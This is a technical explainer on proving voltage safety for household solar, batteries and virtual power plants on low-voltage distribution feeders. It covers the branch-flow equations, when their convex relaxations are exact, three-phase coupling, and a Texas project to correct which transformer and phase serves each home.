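# Safety guarantees for electricity distribution networks and household energy devices

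## How low-voltage networks differ from transmission, and what a safety guarantee needs

An electricity distribution network carries power from the high-voltage transmission system to homes and businesses over medium- and low-voltage wires. For most of the twentieth century, power flowed through it in one direction, and the distribution operator, the company that runs it, could manage with a fair estimate of each street's highest demand. Such an estimate is no longer enough, because households now own rooftop solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and remotely controlled thermostats. These devices send power back into the network or draw it in large blocks, often on instructions from software.

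Control engineers and AI safety researchers have developed ways to prove that an automatic controller will keep a physical system within stated limits. Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the system. Transmission operators have good models, but distribution operators often do not know even which of the three live wires in a street supplies a given house.

### The route to a home

Large power stations and wind farms feed the transmission system, which in Great Britain runs mostly at 400,000 and 275,000 volts. Its lines carry three alternating currents, called phases, which peak a third of a cycle apart. The phases carry nearly equal loads, so engineers can calculate one and infer the other two. The lines form a mesh, so power can reach a substation by several routes. *Cross-Atlantic Research Agenda for Scalable Grid Architectures and Distributed Flexibility* (Almassalkhi, Hamilton and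 colleagues, 2026) puts losses on such networks at 1 to 3%, compared with 2 to 10% on a distribution feeder.

Substations step the voltage down in stages. In Britain, a primary substation typically turns 33,000 volts into 11,000 and sends the power out along medium-voltage feeders, which operators usually run as branching trees with a single route to each point. Several hundred thousand street transformers stand along these feeders, according to *Voltage Management in a Net Zero Electricity System*, a 2026 report by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) for the energy regulator Ofgem. Each transformer turns 11,000 volts into 433 volts between phases, which is 250 volts between any phase and the neutral, the shared return wire.

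The last stretch is the low-voltage (LV) feeder, usually a cable under the pavement with three phase conductors and a neutral. A short service cable branches off to each home, and most British homes connect to only one phase. Danish homes, by contrast, connect to all three, and operators work with installers to spread heat pumps and car chargers across the phases. American utilities mostly lack that option, as Almassalkhi and colleagues explain, and sometimes move a customer's whole connection to another phase instead.

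Almost every primary substation has automatic voltage control, which changes the transformer's winding ratio while the transformer is running. Street transformers have a switch for the same purpose, but an engineer has to take the load off the transformer before turning the switch, which usually means a short power cut. The network below the primary substation therefore generally cannot correct the voltage automatically, and one setting has to suit a whole district.

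### Great Britain's two networks compared

The count of transmission substations below comes from National Grid's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* and covers only England and Wales. The ratios in the last row are typical values for standard lines and cables.

| | Transmission | Low-voltage networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Over 300 substations | Several hundred thousand street transformers, well over 25 million homes |
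| Measurement rate | Every few seconds, and many times a second at some sites | Commonly half-hourly |
| Redundancy of measurements | More readings than unknowns | Fewer readings than unknowns |
| Accuracy of records | Surveyed assets, with live reports of switch positions | Incomplete, especially on which phase serves which home |
| Owners of connected devices | Mostly companies bound by a technical code | Mostly households |
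| Resistance divided by reactance | About 0.1 or less | Roughly 1.5 to 4 |

What anyone can prove about a network depends on whether it has redundant measurements. Operators estimate the voltage at each node by finding the set of voltages that best fits all the readings, a process called state estimation. When there are more readings than unknowns, operators can detect a faulty meter because its value conflicts with the rest. When there are too few readings, operators fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are guesses based on typical consumption, and the data may not contradict a wrong guess. *A Novel Topology Recovery Method for Low Voltage Distribution Networks* (2025) says that distribution networks have few voltage meters and almost no measurements of the flow along lines.

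Zimmermann, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Scenario-Based Grid Simulations with State Estimation*, simulated two German reference networks, one rural and one urban. Without an instrument at the street transformer, the median error in the estimated voltage ranged from 6 to 42%, however many homes had smart meters. A 6% error is about 14 volts on a 230-volt supply. A single measurement at the transformer cut the median error to between 0.5 and 1.4%. The median doesn't reflect the largest errors, though, and the German industry target is an error below 2% in 99 cases out of 100. The rural network with poor equipment narrowly missed that target. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite a study in which one measurement at the transformer's supply line was not nearly enough to meet a stricter 0.5% target in five of six test networks.

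Vieira Fernandes (2026) estimates the state of a feeder with only one live reading, the power entering at its head, in *Circuit-Embedded Feeder-State Reconstruction for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks under Extreme Measurement Sparsity*. The method takes the wiring as known, so it makes up for missing measurements by relying more on the records.

British operators are adding transformer monitors at different speeds. One manufacturer's 25,000 devices cover 5.5 million homes, about a fifth of the country's homes, according to Electrical Times' *VisNet surpasses 25,000 Hubs in the field milestone* (2025). In north-west England, monitors covered 60% of one operator's customers by March 2025, and SP ENW's *DFES* dataset aggregates their readings by half-hour. SP Energy Networks' *Network Visibility Strategy* sets out a plan to raise coverage from 14% to 76% of customers by monitoring only transformers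 rated at 200 kVA or more, which excludes small rural transformers.

### How exported power raises the voltage

The last row of the table determines what moves the voltage. Reactance is the opposition to alternating current that comes from a wire's magnetic field. Suppose a home sends out real power P and reactive power Q, the part of the flow that swings back and forth and does no net work. Through a line of resistance R and reactance X, the voltage at the home rises by approximately

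ΔV ≈ (P × R + Q × X) / V

On a transmission line, the reactance X is around ten times the resistance R or more, so voltage depends mainly on reactive power, and operators can treat voltage and the flow of real power as nearly separate problems. On a low-voltage cable, R is usually larger than X, so every kilowatt a household exports raises the voltage at that household.

If a home near the end of a long feeder exports 5 kW of real power and no reactive power at 230 volts, the current is 5,000 / 230 = 21.7 amps. This current flows along the phase conductor and back through the neutral. If that loop has a resistance of 0.4 ohm, the voltage at the home is 21.7 × 0.4 = 8.7 volts higher than at the transformer, a rise of 3.8%. If the transformer is at 230 volts instead, the rise is slightly smaller, at 8.4 volts, because the higher voltage at the home means less current is needed to carry the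 same power.

British law allows a home's supply to range from 216.2 to 253 volts, which is 230 volts plus 10% or minus 6%. Engineers also write this range as 0.94 to 1.10 "per unit" (p.u.), meaning multiples of the nominal voltage. A home at 230 volts has 23 volts of room for export, but few homes have that much because the average British supply is about 243 volts. The average is this high because the nominal voltage was 240 until 1995 and the standard street transformer still follows a design for that figure, as Dunk and Callum (2025) show in *Modernising Statutory Voltage Limits*. From 243 volts, our single exporter reaches 251.7 volts, which is 1.3 volts below the legal limit.

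Neighbours export solar power at the same time because the sun shines on all of them. Suppose half of the 0.4 ohm lies in each home's own service cable and half in the main cable, which the homes join at the same point. If n homes on one phase each export a current I, the voltage at each home rises by I × (0.2 + 0.2n). Two homes exporting 5 kW each raise the voltage by 13 volts, and three raise it by 17.4. Starting from 243 volts, two homes exporting bring both to 256 volts, which is over the limit, and three bring all of them to about 260.

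If the three homes are on three different phases, the return currents cancel in the shared neutral. The neutral accounts for half of the main cable's 0.2 ohm, so the voltage at each home rises by only 21.7 × 0.3 = 6.5 volts, to 249.5 volts, which is inside the limit. Whether the street is legal therefore depends on which phase each home is connected to, and the operator may never have recorded that.

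Breaches of this kind are already common. The IET cites evidence that up to 5% of British LV customers experience sustained voltages above the legal maximum of 253 volts, and finds that the share is rising. The network companies propose lowering the legal minimum to 207 volts and using the wider range from 2028. The maximum would not change, but operators could run their transformers at a lower voltage, leaving more room for the voltage rise that solar causes.

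### Devices, aggregators and virtual power plants

A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small device on the distribution network that generates, stores or shifts power, such as a set of solar panels, a battery or a car charger. An aggregator is a firm that controls many customers' devices and offers their combined response to a market or an operator. A virtual power plant (VPP) is a fleet of household devices that an aggregator runs as if they were one power station.

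Australia has more rooftop solar per head than any other country. *Australia's battery boom transforming the energy grid* (Mehra, 2026) reported in August that one home in three, 4.3 million in all, has panels, with a total capacity of 28.3 gigawatts. In South Australia the share is 45%, and SA Power Networks' *CSIP-AUS Connect* reports that rooftop solar alone at one point produced 113% of the state's demand. The market operator forecasts that rooftop capacity in the national market, which excludes Western Australia, will grow from 25.1 gigawatts in 2026 to 42.5 in 2036, according to PV Tech's *AEMO charts Australia's rooftop solar boom to 42.5GW by 2036* (2025).

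Home batteries are being installed even faster. A federal subsidy had supported 500,000 installations by mid-August 2026, about a year after it began. By 9 November the total was 600,000, according to *"Deniers and delayers:" Bowen marks 600,000 cheaper home batteries* (Vorrath, 2026), published that day. The increase between those dates averages more than a thousand installations a day. Over three quarters of the first 500,000 went to outer suburbs and regional areas, according to *Half a million cheaper home batteries bringing down bills for Australian homes*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese and Energy Minister Bowen. Feeders in these areas tend to be long, which gives them more resistance.

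Most of these batteries are controlled only by their owners. The competition regulator estimates that 24% of battery owners belong to a VPP, while surveys by Energy Consumers Australia (2026) found between 4 and 10%. The organisation attributes the gap partly to timing and method. *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) describes the largest VPP deployment so far, during a heatwave at the start of December 2026. It used just over 7,000 batteries, little more than 1% of the subsidised total. Coordinated control of household devices is still small in scale, but the market operator forecasts that half of battery owners will take part in the long term.

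Growth on that scale will worsen an existing problem, which is that aggregators know what each battery is doing but have little information about the wires, while distribution operators have some information about the wires but little about the batteries. In the United States, a federal rule, Order 2222, lets utilities block an aggregator's commands when those commands would endanger local reliability. Almassalkhi and colleagues point out that the order does not specify how a utility should decide this or what data it would need.

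### What a guarantee consists of

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of methods that would settle such decisions by proof, using a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an action affects the system. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that an action, or a controller that will choose many actions, meets the specification according to the model, and issues a certificate that others can check. The specification depends on the model, because a formal limit on the voltage at a home can be written only if the model includes homes and voltages. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) makes this point. It sets out a programme of the same name at the British research agency ARIA, whose possible early demonstrations include grid balancing.

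For the street of three solar homes, the world model is the voltage equation together with the cable resistances, the phase of each home and the voltage at the transformer. The specification is that every home stays between 216.2 and 253 volts. Write u for a command to the devices, w for everything uncertain (demand, sunshine, the exact resistances) and W for the range of w that the model allows. The verifier then has to show that

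for every w in W, and at every home, 216.2 ≤ v(u, w) ≤ 253.

A weaker version bounds the probability of a breach instead of excluding it.

Either way, the limit is guaranteed only if the assumptions hold. Suppose the records place the three homes on three different phases, and the verifier correctly certifies 5 kW of export from each, at 249.5 volts. If all three homes are in fact on one phase, the same export raises the voltage to about 260 volts. The proof is still valid, but it relied on incorrect phase records.

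A cautious designer can widen W to include every possible arrangement of phases. The guarantee then holds even if the phase records are wrong, but the export limits are lower. With 10 volts of headroom, each of the three homes may export only about 2.9 kW if they might all be on one phase, compared with about 7.7 kW if the operator knew they were on separate phases. Households therefore lose solar output every sunny day, even if the homes are actually on separate phases. A dynamic operating envelope, an export limit that the operator recalculates as conditions change, can recover some of that output. South Australia's operator uses one.

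A guarantee for household devices on an LV feeder rests on five assumptions in particular.

1. The wiring records are correct. The model needs the right phase, line and transformer for every customer, and the right devices behind each meter. Australia's market operator lists better data in its national register of devices among its priorities.

2. Measurements arrive in time. A half-hourly average can hide a brief excursion. The IET's *Energy Networks Association*, a response to the consultation on voltage limits, reports solar inverters (the electronics that connect panels to the grid) tripping on spikes shorter than half a second. It also finds that access to data from meters, chargers and inverters is often limited and delayed.

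3. The equations are valid. The formula above ignores the magnetic coupling between conductors and treats the current as fixed when it depends on the voltage. With three homes exporting on one phase, the fixed current alone makes the calculated voltage nearly 2 volts too high. A controller that works close to the limit on thousands of unevenly loaded feeders needs a bound on such errors.

4. Devices behave as specified. British rules require a small solar inverter to stay connected at any sustained voltage below 258.2 volts. The IET has evidence of inverters disconnecting well below their test thresholds, which takes generation off the system at moments when the model counts it as present.

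5. People act as predicted. The Sydney VPP customer whom Mehra interviewed lets an energy retailer run the battery but can override it at any time. Households also buy cars, add panels and leave VPPs without consulting the distribution operator.

Better measurement can test some of these assumptions. Voltage readings from each home can show that a phase record is wrong, and an early inverter trip is visible in the data. But a prediction about how households will respond to a command can be tested only by sending the command.

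## Power flow on unbalanced feeders, and when its convex relaxation is exact

To certify an export from a home, a verifier has to solve the power-flow equations, which give the voltages and currents on a feeder from the power that each home draws or injects. The equations are nonlinear, so a search for the best commands that satisfy them can be slow or stop at a poor answer. Many engineers instead solve a convex relaxation, an easier problem that loosens one constraint. The relaxation is exact when its solution also solves the original problem. When it is not exact, its solution can show a voltage within legal limits at a home where the real voltage is outside them.

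### The branch-flow equations

Engineers commonly model tree-shaped (radial) feeders with the branch-flow equations, which Baran and Wu published in 1989 for a study of where to put capacitors. Farivar and Low (2012), in *Branch Flow Model*, turned them into a method for choosing the best operating point. The version below treats the three phases as one and follows the sign convention of Gan, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Exact Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks*, where power flowing towards the substation, such as solar exports, is positive.

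Each line takes the number of the node at its outer end. For node i, let j be the next node towards the substation.

Real power: Pᵢ = pᵢ + Σₕ (Pₕ − rₕLₕ)

Reactive power: Qᵢ = qᵢ + Σₕ (Qₕ − xₕLₕ)

Voltage: vᵢ = vⱼ + 2(rᵢPᵢ + xᵢQᵢ) − (rᵢ² + xᵢ²)Lᵢ

Current: Lᵢ = (Pᵢ² + Qᵢ²) / vᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pᵢ, qᵢ | Real and reactive power that node i injects (negative if it consumes) |
| Pᵢ, Qᵢ | Real and reactive power entering line i at its outer end |
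| rᵢ, xᵢ | Resistance and reactance of line i |
| Lᵢ | Square of the current in line i |
| vᵢ | Square of the voltage at node i |
| Σₕ | Sum over the lines that reach node i from further out |

In the power equations, the power leaving a node towards the substation equals the node's own injection plus the power arriving from beyond it, after losses. Because v is a squared voltage, the voltage equation without its last term reduces to the earlier approximation for the voltage rise at a home.

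Voltage angles do not appear in these equations. Farivar and Low proved that on a radial network any solution determines the angles. On a meshed network the angle differences must also add up to zero around every loop, a condition that is hard to handle. In this respect distribution networks are easier to analyse than transmission networks.

An optimal power flow problem asks for the injections that minimise some cost while satisfying these equations, the device ratings and the voltage limits. It would be convex if every point on the straight line between two permitted points were also permitted, and a solver could then never get stuck at a second-best answer. The current equation prevents this, because it confines the solution to a curved surface. Low (2014), in *Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow, Part II*, shows that no point strictly between two solutions is itself a solution. Farivar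 and Low therefore replace the equals sign in that one equation:

Lᵢ ≥ (Pᵢ² + Qᵢ²) / vᵢ

The permitted region now includes everything on one side of the surface and is convex. If the cost and the device limits are also convex, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly.

The relaxed problem allows every physically possible solution, along with some impossible ones. If it has no solution, neither does the original, which proves that the set of demands cannot be met. Finding a solution to the relaxed problem does not prove that the demands can be met, because the current in that solution may be larger than its power and voltage imply, which cannot happen on a real feeder.

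### A false certificate on one line

Take a single line from a street transformer, node 1, to a solar home, node 2. In per-unit terms let v₁ = 1, r = 0.05 and x = 0.02. The home exports p = 1.2 with no reactive power, and its squared voltage v₂ may not exceed 1.10. On a 230-volt supply, with 6.6 kW as the unit of power, this is a line with 0.4 ohm of resistance and 0.16 ohm of reactance, an export of 7.9 kW and a limit of 241 volts. The voltage equation becomes

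v₂ = 1 + 2 × 0.05 × 1.2 − (0.05² + 0.02²)L = 1.12 − 0.0029L

The current equation requires L = 1.44 / v₂. Together, the two equations give L = 1.29 and v₂ = 1.116, which is over the limit. The relaxed problem requires only that L be at least 1.44 / v₂, so a solver can set L to 6.9. That lowers v₂ to 1.10, which is within the limit, so the relaxed problem allows the export.

| | Relaxed solution | Real feeder |
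|---|---|---|
| Squared current L | 6.9 | 1.29 |
| Current | 75 amps | 33 amps |
| Power lost in the line | 2.3 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Squared voltage v₂ | 1.10 | 1.116 |
| Voltage at the home | 241 volts | 243 volts |

The fictitious current lowers the voltage because it wastes almost 2 kW of the export on the way to the transformer. A current limit in the model would rule it out only if set below 75 amps, and the main fuse of a British home is often rated at 80 or 100. Putting the accepted values back into the original current equation catches the error, because it gives 1.44 / 1.10 = 1.31 instead of 6.9.

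Low describes the same failure geometrically. With the injection fixed, the physically possible states are the two points where a straight line crosses the curved surface. The one with the smaller current is normal operation, and the other is a near-collapse of the voltage. The relaxation also allows every point on the segment between them. An upper limit on voltage sets a lower limit on L. If that limit excludes the normal state, every remaining point on the segment except the near-collapse is physically impossible.

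Whether a solver reaches such a point depends partly on the objective. Suppose the home can reduce its export, and the objective is to maximise p. L does not appear in this objective, so the solver can increase L without penalty, which allows more export. The real maximum is p = 1.028, or 6.8 kW, but the solver returns 1.2 or whatever the inverter's rating allows.

Now suppose the objective is to minimise net import at the transformer, rL − p. Beyond an export of 1.028, each extra unit needs 2r / (r² + x²) = 34.5 more units of L to hold the voltage down. These add 34.5 × 0.05 = 1.72 units of loss, so exporting more would increase net import. The solver stops at 1.028, where the current equation holds exactly and the certificate is true.

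This protection depends on the cable, because the extra loss per unit of export, 2r² / (r² + x²), is greater than one only if r is greater than x. Low-voltage cables usually meet this condition, but many medium-voltage lines do not. The objective also does not help if the home cannot reduce its export, because no value of L below 6.9 then satisfies the voltage limit.

### What the exactness theorems require

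Farivar and Low proved that on a radial network the relaxation is exact if the following conditions hold.

- The original problem has a solution.
- The cost is convex, rises strictly with the squared current in every line, does not rise when loads rise, and does not depend directly on the line flows.
- No load has an upper limit, in either real or reactive power.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal solution has too much current in some line, so that L exceeds (P² + Q²) / v. We can reduce L by a small amount ε and let the nodes at the two ends of the line each consume an extra rε/2 of real power and xε/2 of reactive power. The power balances still hold and no voltage changes, but the cost falls, so the original solution was not optimal.

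In effect, the argument turns fictitious losses into real consumption, so it needs loads without limits. In the example above, the solar home would need to use about 1 kW more real power and 0.4 kvar more reactive power for its actual voltage to match the accepted one. A home with a hot-water tank might be able to use the extra real power on a sunny afternoon, but an operator cannot count on every home to do so.

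Gan and colleagues drop the assumption about loads. They require an upper bound on every injection, a cost of substation power that rises strictly with the amount drawn, and two further conditions.

Gan and colleagues' voltage condition uses a simplified model that ignores losses. In this model, the flow in a line is the sum of all injections beyond it, and the voltage equation loses its last term. They prove that the model's estimate of the squared voltage, v̂, is never below the true value, v. The condition requires v̂ to stay within the upper limit at every node in every solution of the relaxed problem.

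The line condition concerns how a change in one line affects the lines nearer the substation. For each line, define the matrix

Aᵢ = I − (2 / v_min) (rᵢ, xᵢ)ᵀ (P̂ᵢ⁺, Q̂ᵢ⁺)

where I is the identity matrix, v_min is the lower limit on squared voltage at node i, and P̂ᵢ⁺ and Q̂ᵢ⁺ are the largest flows towards the substation that the injection bounds allow, or zero if there are none. Number the lines on any path outwards from the substation. Then for every stretch from line s to line t, both entries of

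Aₛ Aₛ₊₁ … Aₜ₋₁ (rₜ, xₜ)ᵀ

must be positive. Physically, if a line loses less power, more power must flow towards the substation on every line between it and the substation. An operator can check this in advance from the network data, and it holds automatically if every node only consumes.

Heavy solar export makes both conditions harder to meet, because it raises P̂ᵢ⁺ in the line condition and pushes v̂ up to the limit. Gan and colleagues measured how far they could scale up the solar and capacitors on several networks before the line condition failed. The factor was 2.5 on a Californian network whose solar capacity was 57% of peak load, but only 1.3 on another where it was 130%.

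The voltage condition is harder to use, because an operator cannot check it before solving the problem. Gan and colleagues avoid this by adding the constraint v̂ ≤ v_max, where v_max is the upper limit, and they prove that the modified problem has an exact relaxation whenever the line condition holds. The added constraint removes some capacity near the limit. In the two-node example it becomes 1 + 0.1p ≤ 1.10, so the home may export 1.0 instead of 1.028, a loss of less than 3%. Across six test networks, Gan and colleagues estimated that the modification lowers a squared-voltage limit of 1.21 by at most 0.036. On a 230-volt supply, that would reduce the maximum from 253 volts to about 249. The estimate comes from 1,000 random samples for each network, so it does not bound the worst case.

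For a safety certificate, the inequality v ≤ v̂ may be more useful than the exactness theorem. Any set of exports that satisfies v̂ ≤ v_max keeps the real voltage within the upper limit, whatever the objective and even if the relaxation is not exact. The inequality does not protect against low voltage. De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*, computed limits for a small 230-volt feeder with the lossless model and with the full equations. For export, the lossless model allowed 67.1 kW and the full equations 70.9 kW, so the simplification was safe. For import, the lossless model allowed 32.8 kW, more than the 30.4 kW that the full equations allowed.

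### Objections to the theorems

Christakou, Tomozei and colleagues (2015), in *AC OPF in Radial Distribution Networks*, argue that Farivar and Low's method is not exact for real networks. One of their objections is that the method limits only the current through a cable's resistance and reactance. The currents at the cable's two ends are different, because a cable also acts as a capacitor along its length and draws a charging current. On a simulated 24.9 kV network with three cables, Christakou and colleagues found that the true current exceeded an 80-amp limit by up to 18% when they made the cables 7.5 times longer. With heavy consumption and little generation, the excess was nearly 40%. When they corrected the limit, the problem remained convex, but the relaxation was no longer exact on one of the three cables.

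Christakou and colleagues also show that, when loads have no upper limit, the optimal solution can require consumption that no group of customers could produce. With high generation and low demand, it multiplied one node's real consumption by 23.6 and its reactive consumption by 92. It also cut another node's power factor, the share of its apparent power that does useful work, from 0.98 to 0.03. They object to the alternative theorems that limit loads because these remove the upper limit on voltage, and voltage rise is the problem that renewable generation causes.

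The objection about charging current matters much less on a residential street, where a 230-volt cable with the capacitance used in the tests draws under 0.02 amps per kilometre. Farivar and Low had noted that a model with line capacitance needs a different flow limit. Paolone, one of the critics, later published an exact convex formulation with Nick and others that includes these "transverse" components. *Approximating Dispatchable Regions in Three-Phase Radial Networks* (2025) cites that formulation.

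Farivar and Low describe their condition on loads as sufficient but not necessary, and report simulations in which the relaxation was exact without it. This is of little help to a verifier, which must establish exactness for the particular feeder it is checking. The modified problem of Gan and colleagues is more useful because it limits loads and keeps the upper limit on voltage. Its remaining weakness is that it assumes the three phases are balanced. Four of the six test networks were unbalanced feeders published by IEEE, and Gan and colleagues split every load evenly across the phases and removed the coupling between them before testing.

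### How one phase changes the voltage on another

On a real feeder, a current in one phase changes the voltage on the other two through its magnetic field and through the neutral that the phases share. Engineers describe this effect as mutual impedance, with a resistance rₘ and a reactance xₘ. The impedance of a line is then a 3 × 3 matrix, with each phase's own impedance on the diagonal and the mutual impedances elsewhere.

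Gan and Low (2014), in *Convex Relaxations and Linear Approximation for Optimal Power Flow*, derived a linear three-phase model by assuming that losses are small and that the three voltages are nearly equal in size and a third of a cycle apart. Suppose that phase b peaks after phase a, and phase c after phase b. If the phases export P(a), P(b) and P(c) with no reactive power, and every pair has the same mutual impedance, the squared voltage on phase a rises along the line by

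2r × P(a) + (√3xₘ − rₘ) × P(b) − (√3xₘ + rₘ) × P(c)

The square roots appear because the currents are a third of a cycle apart. The coefficient of P(c) is always negative, so an export on phase c lowers the voltage on phase a. The coefficient of P(b) can have either sign.

In the earlier example of a street with three solar homes on separate phases, each exporting 5 kW, each home's export raises its own voltage by 8.7 volts. The shared neutral gives a mutual resistance of 0.1 ohm. If there is no mutual reactance, each neighbour's export lowers that voltage by 1.1 volts, which leaves the rise of 6.5 volts calculated earlier. With a mutual reactance of 0.05 ohm, the home on phase b lowers the voltage on phase a by only 0.1 volts, and the home on phase c lowers it by 2.0. The total reduction is the same while all three export, but if the home on phase c stops, the voltage on phase a goes up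 by 2 volts even though the street is exporting less. If a home's phase is recorded wrongly, its power goes into the wrong term of the formula.

Gan and Low tested the linear model on four IEEE feeders and a real Californian network with 2,065 nodes. The model's voltages were within 0.0016 per unit of those from the full equations, or about 0.4 volts on a 230-volt supply, and its power flows were within 5.3%. These errors are small, but they were measured at particular operating points. Gan and Low do not prove a three-phase counterpart of v ≤ v̂, so a verifier that relies on the linear model has to add a margin that nobody has proved sufficient.

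### The semidefinite relaxation

Gan and Low also relaxed the full three-phase equations. For each line they collect the products of voltages and currents into one matrix,

M = [ v S ; Sᴴ L ]

where v now holds the products of the phase voltages with one another, L those of the phase currents, and S those of voltages with currents. The superscript H means transposing the matrix and reversing the sign of its imaginary parts. For a full three-phase line, M has six rows and six columns.

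Physical voltages and currents give a matrix M that has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row, and is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative. Gan and Low drop the rank requirement but keep M positive semidefinite, which leaves a convex problem called a semidefinite program. With a single phase, M is a 2 × 2 matrix, and rank one means vL = P² + Q², the current equation. Dropping the rank requirement leaves vL ≥ P² + Q², so Gan and Low's method is the same relaxation extended to three phases.

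To test exactness, Gan and Low divided the second-largest eigenvalue of each matrix by the largest, a ratio that is zero for a matrix of rank one. With voltage limits of plus or minus 10%, the ratio was below one in ten million on all five networks. With limits of 5%, it was 0.71 on the 34-node feeder, so the solution there was not physical. Gan and Low say this is because the original problem has no solution at the tighter limits, although their text names the 13-node feeder instead. If so, the relaxation has returned an answer to a problem that has no solution, as it does in the two-node example.

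Gan and Low wrote the relaxation in two forms and proved that each is exact if and only if the other is. In the tests, however, rounding errors ruined one form's results on three of the five networks, because that form subtracts voltages that are almost equal. For the 123-node feeder, it gave a minimum power loss of minus 7,140 kW, while the other form gave 230 kW. A smaller error of this kind might not be as easy to spot as a negative loss, so a certificate needs a check on the arithmetic as well as on the theorem.

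### Results since 2014

Gan and Low showed only by experiment that the relaxation is exact on three-phase networks. Zhou, Chen and Low (2019) gave sufficient conditions for exactness on unbalanced radial networks in *Sufficient Conditions for Exact Semidefinite Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow*. *Approximating Dispatchable Regions in Three-Phase Radial Networks* uses conditions of this type to estimate which combinations of injections a network can accept. An operator can rely on such a theorem for a particular feeder only if it can confirm, from the impedances and phase connections in its records, that the feeder meets the conditions.

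Delta connections complicate the problem further. A delta-connected device sits between two phases instead of between a phase and the neutral, so its power depends on two voltages and the model needs extra variables. *Exactness of OPF Relaxation on Three-phase Radial Networks with Delta Connections* (2020) addresses when the relaxation remains exact with such devices. *Linearized Optimal Power Flow for Multiphase Radial Networks with Delta Connections* (2022) offers a linear model and compares it with the full equations and two convex relaxations on IEEE feeders. In those tests the substation was the only generator, and voltages could range from 0.8 to 1.2 per unit. The tests therefore did not cover homes exporting solar power under a tight upper voltage limit, which is the combination that causes trouble on streets with rooftop solar.

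Recent work on export limits often does without the relaxation. De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems*, use either the linear three-phase model or the full nonconvex equations, which they solve with a general-purpose solver. The solver may miss the best answer, but any answer it returns satisfies the current equation to within numerical tolerance. For safety, satisfying the equation matters more than finding the optimum, because a street that exports slightly less than it could is still within its voltage limits.

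Solving the full equations verifies only the operating point that the solver found. On a balanced feeder, we can use the linear model to prove that if voltages are within the legal range when every home exports at its limit, they stay within it when some homes export less. On an unbalanced feeder, the negative coefficients between phases invalidate that proof, so voltages can be within the legal range when every home exports at its limit but leave it when one home exports nothing.

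## Texas: correcting the records of which home is on which transformer and phase

To use the equations for an unbalanced feeder, an operator has to know which transformer and phase supply each home. Software that estimates voltages usually assumes the operator's records are correct, which *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) describes as standard practice. Oncor, which runs the wires in Dallas, Fort Worth and other parts of Texas, worked with Arizona State University to measure and correct the errors in its records for three feeders. *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of the records at about 80% before correction and over 95% afterwards. The study used data from 8,331 smart meters, though the three feeders serve 10,916 premises.

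A typical American transformer takes power from a single phase and serves only a few homes, unlike a British street transformer. The Texas feeders average from 2 to 12 premises per transformer. Because a home's phase follows from its transformer, a home listed under the wrong transformer may also be listed on the wrong phase. Li and colleagues give detailed Texas results for transformers but no separate accuracy for phases.

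### How records go wrong

Crews who restore power after a storm may change connections temporarily, and the records do not always show the changes. Staff enter some locations by hand. Oncor also keeps its maps, outage reports, meter readings and customer bills in separate systems that do not update together. Field inspectors found meters listed under transformers that were miles away or on the far side of a highway or river.

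Some errors are harder to correct because the records omit an item entirely. In *Identifying Common Errors in Distribution System Models*, Blakely, Reno and Peppanen examined a feeder with about 1,000 customers in the north-eastern United States. They found a transformer and a set of solar panels that were missing from the utility's model, and about 40 customers with meter data but no location. One transformer in the model turned out to be two, on different phases.

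### The correction method

The method in Texas starts from the existing records and changes only the entries that look wrong.

1. Geocoding software converts each address into coordinates. The method then divides the distance from a home to its recorded transformer by the distance to the nearest one, and flags the home if the ratio is above 3. One home had a ratio of 5.03.

2. The method compares voltages, which the meters record as 15-minute averages. Homes on one transformer share part of a circuit, so their voltages tend to rise and fall together. A correlation coefficient measures this, with 1 meaning that two voltages move in perfect step and 0 that they are unrelated. The method flags a home whose correlation with every other home on its recorded transformer is low.

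3. For each flagged home, the method takes the few nearest transformers and sorts the homes around them into clusters with similar voltages and locations. It assigns the flagged home to the transformer that serves most of its cluster.

4. The result has to be physically possible. Each home must have exactly one transformer, which keeps the network radial, and the homes' combined peak must not exceed the transformer's rating. One 10 kVA transformer could supply 8 kW at an assumed power factor of 0.8, but the homes listed under it had a peak of 11.3 kW. Reassignment removed the overload.

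5. Each new connection receives a confidence score, based on how much worse the alternatives fit.

*Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents these steps as an approximate solution to a single optimisation problem that penalises mismatched voltages, long distances and departures from the existing records, subject to the physical limits.

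A transformer can be overloaded even when the records are right, for instance because of a new car charger. Treating that overload as a record error would assign a correctly recorded home to the wrong transformer.

The results of the third step depend on the number of candidate transformers. Using two or three candidates gave the same answers in all four test regions, but using four changed the answers in three of them. With four candidates, the home with the distance ratio of 5.03 went back to the transformer identified as implausible in the first step. Li and colleagues recommend using two candidates, which makes the answers more stable but excludes the right transformer whenever it is the third nearest.

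### Why voltage correlation fails in dense districts

A home's voltage depends on the voltage that reaches its transformer, which varies in much the same way for neighbouring transformers, and on the drop along the wires from there to the home. In a dense district those wires are short, so the drop is small and homes on adjacent transformers have almost identical voltage histories. Li and colleagues compared four homes on two such transformers and found a correlation above 0.95 between every pair. In another case, homes on one transformer had correlations of only about 0.65 with one another and correlated more strongly with homes on the next transformer. Correlation alone would have merged the two groups, but adding locations separated them. Locations also become ambiguous where several transformers serve overlapping areas.

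Identifying a home's phase and identifying its transformer work best with different data. *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (Lee, Rehm and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a home draws a lot of power, the large voltage drop in its own service wire hides the variation it shares with other homes on its phase. To identify phases, the method therefore uses only periods when both homes being compared draw less than about 2 kW. To identify transformers, it discards periods of very low consumption, because the voltage drop in the shared wires distinguishes one transformer from the next.

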